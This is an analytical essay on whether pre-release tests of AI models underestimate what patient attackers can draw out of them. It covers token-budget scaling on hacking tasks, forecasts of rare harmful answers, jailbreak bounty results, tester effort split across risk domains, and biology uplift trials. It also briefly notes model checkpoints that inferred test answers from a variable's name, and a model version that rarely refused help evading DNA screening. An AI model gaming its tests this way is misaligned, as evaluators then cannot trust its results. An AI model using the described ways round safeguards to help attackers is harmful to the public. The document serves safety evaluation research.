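If one list had 60 campaigns, the other had 40 and 12 were on both, the method ecologists use to count animals would give an estimated total of 200. The two lists together would contain 88, leaving another 112 undiscovered. The real total would probably be higher, because attackers who hide well from a developer probably hide well from investigators too, and because the two sides share tips. Both increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. Investigators would also need to recognise that an attacker had used a particular model, which is often difficult from the victim's side.

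For open-weight models, evidence of misuse has to come from outside the developer: malware containing requests to a model, computers seized by police, court records, and logs from companies that rent out computing power. If investigators routinely recorded which models an attacker used and for how long, evaluators could base their attacker profiles on more than the attackers a few companies happened to catch.

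## How much more does a model achieve when the tester spends more effort?

The Changsha group ran its agents around the clock, which makes sense only if more running time produces more results. How much more depends on how steeply C(r), the best performance someone can reach with resources r, rises as r grows. If C(r) soon stopped rising, an attacker's extra months and money would be wasted, and a short test would be enough. Since 2025, researchers have measured parts of this curve, mostly for hacking, where software can score thousands of attempts automatically.

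### What $36 buys an attacker

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imagined attacker a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, which costs less than $36 to rent. The attacker runs an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, in a basic scaffold and wants it to solve more hacking exercises. No human expert or stronger model helps, and the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded. The attacker can spend the budget in five ways:

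- start the task again from scratch, many times
- allow more rounds of commands within each attempt
- have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- train the model on its own successful attempts at similar tasks
- have the model redesign its scaffold, using practice tasks to choose the best version

The main test was 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students. The model solved 58 per cent of them on average with one attempt of up to 20 rounds. The $36 budget raised this by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to about 81 per cent or higher.

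Rewriting the instructions worked best, although it needed only one extra call to the model per attempt. In their own tests at the time, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither let the model revise its instructions between attempts. Training also helped, even with only 33 successful attempts to learn from. Longer training made the model's attempts less varied, so extra tries helped less.

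The gains depend on whether the attacker can reset the target. Someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can retry as often as they like, but a live login page may lock them out after a few failures. An attacker who gets only one try has to improve the agent beforehand through training or a better scaffold, which takes more computing power. At $36, most of the extra danger is therefore to targets that attackers can copy. The Changsha group, for example, tested its code on its own copies of security products.

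The exercises were easy and few, so other models may not gain 40 per cent. Part of the gain also comes from comparing many attempts with one, and a tester who allows 12 attempts already gets some of it. But the budget was only $36. Zhang's lowest money tier goes up to $1,000, about 28 times as much, and a real attacker could also search the web or correct the agent by hand.

### More tokens for the same model

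The clearest evidence that earlier tests underestimated models is in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026. AISI and the security company Irregular ran their private hacking tasks with much higher token limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool for condensing their earlier work so they could keep track of long attempts. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

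AISI also found that success rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. If S(B) is the success rate with B tokens, then

S(B) ≈ a + b × log₂ B

An attacker with budget B_A therefore leads a tester with budget B_E by b × log₂(B_A / B_E). The lead depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, so an attacker who spends 100 times as much as the tester leads by the same number of percentage points whether the tester spent $10 or $10,000.

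AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If that rate held, the model would reach a 50 per cent threshold at about 650 million tokens, which at AISI's prices would cost very roughly $130 to $800 per attempt. AISI did not test this far, and the gains must eventually slow because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. But the price would hardly deter the attackers described earlier, some of whom were using stolen keys.

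More effort helps less consistently in other subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five public tests with the same simple scaffold. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the largest that testers typically use to a much higher limit.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Higher budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
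|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models. The gains in software engineering were small partly because testers already start with large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that performance on the two software tests was about 25 per cent higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million.

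Letting a model submit more than one answer also raised scores on all five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from about 24 per cent for the first answer to 42 per cent when any later answer could count. The gain was 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it wasn't.

AISI reports hacking results for one recent, unnamed model at two token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model had an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 4 hours. For the best models available, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. These times are approximate because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

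Small budgets have this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, which is close to what Bova found for costs. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to most resemble a real break-in. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

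Low token limits also hide progress. Over the past year, the best models' task lengths grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI still used 2.5 million tokens per attempt in a July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models. Keeping the old limit makes new results comparable with earlier ones, but much less informative about what a patient attacker could do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR treats its published task lengths as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference.

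Testers can buy more tokens. Running 71 tasks five times each at $10 per attempt costs about $3,550 per model, although a team that also has to cover biology and other domains will have less to spend on each domain. Query limits and short testing windows are harder to get around. None of these retests used a scaffold designed for the task or further training, as OpenAI did when it tested how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight models. The measured gains are therefore probably smaller than those a skilled attacker could achieve.

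### The worst result among many queries

Extra effort can also mean more people asking more questions. Developers typically test a model with hundreds or thousands of queries, but users of a popular model send billions a day. Suppose testers send 1,000 queries and get no harmful answers. The true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers in about 5 per cent of such tests (0.997^1,000). At that rate, a million similar queries would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue that finding no failures in a finite test isn't evidence that there are none unless testers can justify how they chose the queries and how much use they expect.

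*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for learning more from the same 1,000 queries. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model would give a harmful answer if someone asked it again. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger and account for much of the risk.

Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Q(1,000) is then roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among 1,000 queries. For large n, Jones and colleagues found that

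−log Q(n) ≈ K × n^(−d)

where K and d are positive constants. They estimate these from the ten highest probabilities in the test and then use the formula to predict Q for much larger n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

Suppose a test shows that Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase will shrink it by a third of its current value.

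| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The testers stop at the second row, where even the worst query almost never gets a harmful answer. Among a million queries, somebody will probably send one that works about one time in 15. Anyone who noticed this and repeated the query 50 times would have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

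Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of settings, that figure was 72 per cent. A factor of ten is a big error for a release decision, but the simpler method they tested for comparison did worse and underestimated the risk more often (72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent).

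The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and Wei and colleagues found that this works better than repetition, so the forecasts are probably too low for a determined attacker. The models had also learned to refuse such questions, so the study mostly shows how well refusals hold up at scale rather than what the models know.

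Anthropic's tests of its filters in this period differed in both the effort spent and the system tested. In a closed bug bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. They were attacking a prototype that refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic held a public trial of a version revised to refuse far fewer. In that trial, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and four of them passed all eight levels, one with a single general method. Total hours rose by less than a quarter, so the change of system, or the wider range of people, may explain the result better than the extra effort does.

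### Where the curves flatten

Extra resources would be harmless if performance had already stopped rising by the time testers ran out of budget. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

The value g estimates how many points the model would gain from ten times the budget, and a curve counts as nearly flat if g is below 1. This standard is strict, because a model that scores 60 per cent with 25 million tokens and 61 per cent with 50 million has a g of 3.3 and so counts as still improving.

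All ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six tested on HealthBench had levelled off by 16,000. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference within cybersecurity. Success at attack exercises rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best results in defensive investigations after using tools about 20 times.

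This is mildly reassuring about biological weapons, because an attacker may gain little by buying more tokens if advice on making a weapon behaves like medical advice. However, HealthBench doesn't test weapons work, and an attacker with a laboratory could supply the missing feedback by running experiments and reporting the results to the model.

Scores can also stop rising with one way of spending the budget but not with another. On HealthBench, dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50 to 78 per cent, though the user would still have to recognise the good one. On three of the five public tests, more than 90 per cent of failed attempts ended with tokens left because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens would not have helped those attempts, but new instructions might have.

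Some tests are too easy to show how much extra effort would help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's short tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. An attacker with more resources couldn't score much higher on those tasks, but might still do more damage in a real network.

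Attackers may stop spending well before the curve flattens, because they care about what each success costs. Irregular calculates this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises as more of the money goes to attempts that were never going to work. A criminal with many possible victims would keep the budget near the level where cost per success is lowest, while a spy who needs one particular network might spend far more. Testers therefore need to know which kind of attacker they are imitating.

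A plateau is most convincing when a model fails however much the tester spends. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

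AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so a short evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability when the model is strong and the test is ready. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also evidence about that model. But an attacker who failed with it could succeed without a bigger budget by waiting for its successor.

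## Does it matter that an attacker has one goal while evaluators must cover many?

AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra covered only hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. Someone trying to break into a network can ignore those other subjects. So a developer with far more staff than any attacker might still spend less time on a particular danger than a single attacker who cares about it.

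### Anderson's million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described a similar problem in software. Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from evaluation laboratories, which together provide 10 million hours of testing a year.

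Each hour of testing finds 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 bugs on average. After a year, the attacker has found one bug and the defender 10,000. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is

1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1 per cent

The defender has worked 10,000 times as hard and has almost certainly missed the one bug that matters.

Anderson's paper gives the defender 100,000 bugs found in a year and a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Both figures are ten times what the paper's own inputs give, an error that makes its argument look weaker than it is. Anderson also writes that the defender will find the attacker's bug after ten years. With the corrected figures, the chance after ten years is still below 10 per cent, and by then the attacker has about nine more bugs. The defender would need 69 years for an even chance of finding the attacker's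 first bug.

Anderson considers three ways the defender might escape this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, but the attacker could then recruit 100 volunteers, who together would still do only a hundredth of the defender's work. Second, a single fix, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Third, developers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they could find every bug in it, though Anderson thought this was commercially unlikely.

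The calculation also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Some are easier, and both sides will tend to find those, so the overlap is probably larger than 1 per cent. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) recounts a comparison in which Anderson's fuller statistical model failed to fit the records for Windows 95 and an early version of Red Hat Linux. That is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but the overlap would have to be many times larger before the defender could rely on it.

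### One success is enough, but one failure is not

People who test AI models have an easier task in one respect, because they only need to learn whether the model has the dangerous ability, not find the attacker's particular route to harm. Anderson's defender would find a first bug within about an hour, which is enough to show that someone can break the product.

*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if bugs are dense, removing one changes little, which is discouraging for someone repairing software. But deciding whether to release a model is easier when it has many routes to harm, because even a short test will probably find one.

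Testers still have to check that a success is real. In a protein-binding test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some checkpoints inferred from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer. But once testers have confirmed a success on a task that matters, they don't need to find another.

Anderson's problem applies again to the inability argument, which holds only if no route within the attacker's reach leads to harm. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) similarly argues that the claims made for published defences are "implicitly universal", while an attack needs only one example.

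Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. In Patel's example, a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, and a recording shows the rejection but not the reason. Similarly, a model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill or may have looked in the wrong place. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that a model able to recognise a flaw may still fail many times before it examines the right files with the right assumptions.

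A simple model shows when this matters most. Suppose people find dangerous routes at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of skilled work. Testers spend h_E hours and attackers later spend h_A. The chance that the testers find nothing and the attackers then succeed is

e^(−λh_E) × (1 − e^(−λh_A))

The table uses 50 hours for the testers and 4,800 for the attackers.

| Average time to find a route | Testers find one | Attackers find one | Testers find none, attackers succeed |
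|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99% | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 100 hours | 39% | Almost 100% | 61% |
| 1,000 hours | 5% | 99% | 94% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.5% | 38% | 38% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.05% | 5% | 5% |

A short test is most misleading for routes that take between about 100 and 10,000 hours to find. It will usually catch easier routes, and most attackers will give up before finding much harder ones. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In this model, a clean test does support the limited claim that there is probably no route an attacker could find in a day or so.

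### How many domains one release covers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports evaluations in seven areas. Leaving out general capabilities and the model's own welfare, the card covers about twelve kinds of risk:

- chemical and biological weapons
- automated AI research
- cyberattacks
- harmful requests in general
- child safety
- self-harm and eating disorders
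- political bias and elections
- malicious use of coding and computer-use agents
- influence campaigns
- prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent
- misaligned behaviour
- evasion of safeguards and monitoring

Someone else might divide the list differently, but its scope isn't unusual. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next version's card, has headings in much the same order.

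These domains don't all need the same effort. Testing for political bias doesn't require imitating a state, and software can send a model thousands of harmful requests overnight. Staff time matters more when skilled people have to work with the model. For one biology exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models for 16 hours. If all five worked throughout, that is 80 hours of biologists' time on a single scenario, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Biology contains many other scenarios, so testers have to choose which ones to cover even within one domain.

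Some domains also have weaker tests. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Building a better test would take time the team also needs for other domains, while someone planning an influence campaign could spend months trying the model on real people.

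### Dividing the hours

The 50 and 4,800 hours in the table are illustrative, but easy to reach. Five testers working eight-hour days for three weeks have 600 person-hours, or 50 for each of twelve domains if they divide the time equally. Five attackers who each work 160 hours a month for six months have 4,800 person-hours, all for one domain.

The attackers therefore have 96 times as many hours, or about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 3 percentage points to the success rate, they finish about 20 points ahead. In general, if the testers have H hours for N domains and each doubling adds b points, the gap is

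b × log₂(h_A / H) + b × log₂ N

The left-hand term, 9 points here, is the gap if the testers could spend all their time on one domain. Dividing their time among twelve domains adds another 10.8 points. So covering many domains accounts for slightly more than half of the total gap, even though the two teams are the same size.

| Domains sharing the 600 hours | Hours each | Gap at 1 point per doubling | At 3 points | At 6 points |
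|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 200 | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 | 50 | 7 | 20 | 40 |

The middle row fits a developer that concentrates on three serious domains, like the three in OpenAI's card. The slope matters even more. At 1 point per doubling, the developer could probably ignore the division of effort unless the model was already close to a threshold. At 6 points, a model that succeeded 20 per cent of the time for the testers might succeed 60 per cent for the attackers.

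Measured slopes vary widely by subject, as the previous section showed. In reverse engineering, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9 per cent with one attempt to 68.7 per cent with four, or about 6 points per doubling (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*). But a model's attempts are not equivalent to hours of human work. A skilled person might learn a lot in the first 50 hours and little in the next 500, or make no progress for 500 hours and then find a method that works.

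### Specialists and shared tools

It is pessimistic to assume that evaluators split their time equally across domains, since developers can assign each domain to people who work on nothing else. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on biology, and Irregular tested it on hacking. If four specialists spent three weeks on biology alone, they would have 480 hours, a tenth of the attackers' total. At 3 points per doubling, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 10.

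SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a team focused on one domain can find a weakness in a model's safeguards within weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. It found that an early version of the model, with external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

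Testers can also reuse tools. A scaffold or a system for running thousands of attempts may serve several domains, so testers don't have to divide the hours spent building it by twelve. If half of the 600 hours goes into tools that help equally in every domain, each domain gets 300 shared hours plus 25 of its own, and the gap falls to about 12 points. But general tools rarely help every domain equally. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* warns that designing a scaffold around a known class of bugs can make a system look stronger while narrowing what it can discover.

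### Do results in one domain predict another?

The abilities of recent models seem to rise and fall together only partly, so a thorough hacking test provides limited evidence about biology. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, using figures from OpenAI and noze.

| Test | Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, first attempt | Cyber | 55.9% | 88.0% |
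| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws | Cyber | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI models | Biology | 69% | 83% |
| Questions about human pathogens | Biology | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble (rank correlation) | Biology | 0.529 | 0.528 |

Astra became far better at hacking but hardly improved on two of the three biology tests. It did improve on the third, possibly because that test is largely a programming task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar pattern. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card but didn't improve on several of the biological weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons.

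Even a fairly strong correlation would help only modestly. Suppose scores in two domains had a correlation of 0.7 and testers were uncertain about the second by 10 points either way. Knowing the first score would reduce that uncertainty to 10 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 7 points. It would also help them predict only the score they would get themselves. To predict an attacker's score, they would need to know whether the elicitation gap is similar in both domains. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't, since extra tokens helped far more in some subjects than in others.

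### The attacker has to finish the job

Attackers have to divide their time too, because causing serious harm usually takes many steps. Anthropic describes weapons development as prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. If the five attackers spread 4,800 hours over eight steps, they have 600 hours for each. Testers who spend all 50 of their hours on one of those steps are behind by a factor of 12 instead of 96, which is a gap of about 11 points at 3 points per doubling.

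If every route to a weapon passes through one step, testing that step can help even more. Suppose an attacker using the model can complete it only 5 per cent of the time. The whole plan then succeeds at most 5 per cent of the time, however much the model helps elsewhere. A test of one step can therefore support a claim about every route, which makes this the best answer to Krueger's pessimism. The approach resembles Anderson's idea of making the critical part small enough to check fully.

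But the step has to be unavoidable, and the limit has to hold for the attacker's whole campaign. An attacker who makes ten independent tries at a step with a 5 per cent success rate has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one with money may be able to hire someone who can already do the step. Testers can also choose an unrepresentative step. In a test where models design DNA fragments that avoid screening, every model got full marks on two of the five criteria, but Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that even a full score would mean the design worked in a laboratory.

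In cybersecurity, testers can sometimes run the whole attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did this on a simulated network called Zero Energy, and both Astra models broke in. With models this strong, it is much less reassuring that an attack takes many steps.

### Many attackers trying different things

A released model may face many attackers at once. Anderson's argument depends on different testers finding different bugs, and expert reviews of AI models vary similarly. When chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave with weapons scenarios, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. A developer that had hired only the third expert would have formed a very different impression.

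Many small chances add up, as with RAND's repeated state operations. If a route takes 1,000 hours to find on average, 100 people who each spend 20 hours looking have an 86 per cent chance of finding it between them, compared with 5 per cent for the testers with 50 hours. Attackers who don't care whom they hurt have a further advantage. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) notes that an attack that fails against one system may succeed against another.

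The 86 per cent figure depends on people searching independently and not wasting time on the same ideas. Many beginners will start with the same obvious prompts, which the testers have probably tried already, so 100 beginners may add much less than 2,000 hours of new searching. But if they share what they find, they can avoid repeating each other's failures, and one success may be enough for all of them.

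One of OpenAI's safeguard tests accounts for repeated attacks. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Developers could score capability tests similarly, by reporting whether any of several separate teams succeeded instead of the teams' average result.

Having many attackers helps much less when each must complete a long plan alone. If a task has one step and each person has a 30 per cent chance of completing it, at least one of 100 people will almost certainly succeed. If it has six such steps, each person's chance falls to 0.07 per cent, and the chance that any of the 100 succeeds is about 7 per cent. A large number of attackers is therefore a greater worry for jailbreaks and simple software flaws than for biological weapons, unless the attackers pool their work or the model becomes reliable at most of the steps.

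## Are uplift studies too short to show what determined users could do?

Someone who wants to turn a model's advice into a weapon has to understand it, notice its mistakes and carry it out by hand. Tests that score a model alone don't measure these skills. Uplift studies do, but people learn slowly and researchers can pay for only a limited number of hours. Even the longest laboratory trial so far gave each participant 156 hours, about a month of full-time work.

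The first trials only asked people for plans. In 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the internet in a trial of 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students, and RAND had 36 people of mixed expertise plan biological attacks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy, and RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Los Alamos National Laboratory then ran a practical pilot in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to modify bacteria. It found signs of a benefit but had too few participants to confirm one.

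Three larger trials came out in 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) had novices work on biology problems at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) studied novices working in a laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examined hacking.

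| Trial | Participants | Work and time | Model access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers on creating a biological threat | GPT-4 | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 36, mixed expertise | Written attack plans | Two models, safeguards on | No significant difference |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work with bacteria | A reasoning model | Slight gain, not significant |
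| Anthropic, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Written virus-reconstruction task | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97-fold gain |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Plans for catastrophic biological scenarios | Several models | Scores of 0.64 against 0.37, significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology on a computer; up to 13 hours a task | Several leading models | 4.16-fold gain |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks; 156 hours over eight weeks | Leading models, safety classifiers off | 5.2% against 6.6% finished the core tasks |
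| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people below expert level | Three practice cyberattacks | Leading models, safeguards on | Mostly no significant gain |

Since 2025, gains have been clearest in tasks done on paper or on a computer and weakest in laboratory work. But the trials differ in so many ways that this table cannot show the effect of extra hours.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 with Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

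The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had to pass a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid, and a later task involved measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

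Four of the participants with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). The result surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the completion rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median predictions were 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 per cent with models and 30 per cent without.

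The trial had only nine successes, so it could detect only a very large effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for 40.4 per cent of one group and 18.8 per cent of the other to finish.

Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest loss to more than a doubling, but it is probably not a fivefold gain. The AI group also had more people reach each of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, except the final step of cloning.

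### Was eight weeks enough?

Participants could not study between sessions, email an expert or post a question on a forum. They received four hours of training in using the models. A determined attacker could read every evening for a year, and might already be good at using AI. Active Site gives "the compressed timeframe" as one likely reason for the low success rates in both groups, and Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials so that more people can finish.

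If time was the main obstacle, people should still have been succeeding when the trial ended. The published figures allow a rough check. Let τ be the number of days available for a task, R the average number of those days that participants spent without having succeeded, and p the share who eventually did. The average day of success is then

τ − (τ − R) / p

For cloning without models, the formula gives 44.4 − (44.4 − 41.8) / 0.184, or about day 30. The table shows the result for each task after the warm-up.

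| Task | Success with models | Success without | Days available | Average day, with models | Average day, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 53 | 24 | 28 |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 44 | 30 | 30 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 23 | 11 | 15 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 53 | 34 | 37 |

If successes had been spread evenly over the 44 days of cloning, they would have averaged day 22. The average was day 30, so many came late, some of them in the last two weeks. The formula counts dropouts as people who stayed and failed, and correcting for this would make the averages somewhat later. In the group without models, half had grown cells by about day 45 and 55 per cent by the end, so the share was still rising. The other tasks had too few successes to show a clear trend in the final days, but nothing suggests that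 people had stopped improving.

This alone does not show that the trial understated uplift, because the group without models was still improving too. In the earlier notation, uplift is the difference between C(r) and B(r), and more time raises both. With enough time, nearly everyone might learn to grow cells, and the models' advantage on that task would disappear.

For harder work, the gap between people with and without a model could widen for years before it shrinks. Suppose that people without a model finish the core tasks at a constant rate, with 6.6 per cent finishing within eight weeks, and that a model makes this rate 1.5 times as high. The last column shows how many people each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

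| Length of trial | Finish without a model | Finish with a model | Gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 7% | 10% | 3 points | 940 |
| 6 months | 20% | 28% | 8 points | 320 |
| 1 year | 36% | 49% | 13 points | 180 |
| 2 years | 59% | 74% | 15 points | 120 |
| 4 years | 83% | 93% | 10 points | 130 |

The model gives the same help in every row, yet an eight-week trial would probably miss it. A developer would see a gap of 3 points where a patient attacker would see 13 or 15. Real people don't work at a constant rate, since some give up and others get faster. Even so, when almost nobody finishes, a longer trial should be a much better way to find an effect than a slightly larger one.

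Parry and colleagues report some support for relying on eight-week results anyway. Most of their forecasters expected success in such a trial to correlate with success at making a complete influenza virus over several months. But this is only expert opinion, and the same panel had just overestimated the models' effect.

### Signs that hours were not the main problem

If the models were useful and participants ran out of time, the people who used them most should have done best. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. Their best estimate was that each standard step up in use raised the odds of success by 39 per cent, with an interval from a 29 per cent fall to a 173 per cent rise. People who were struggling may also have asked the models more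 questions, which would hide a real benefit.

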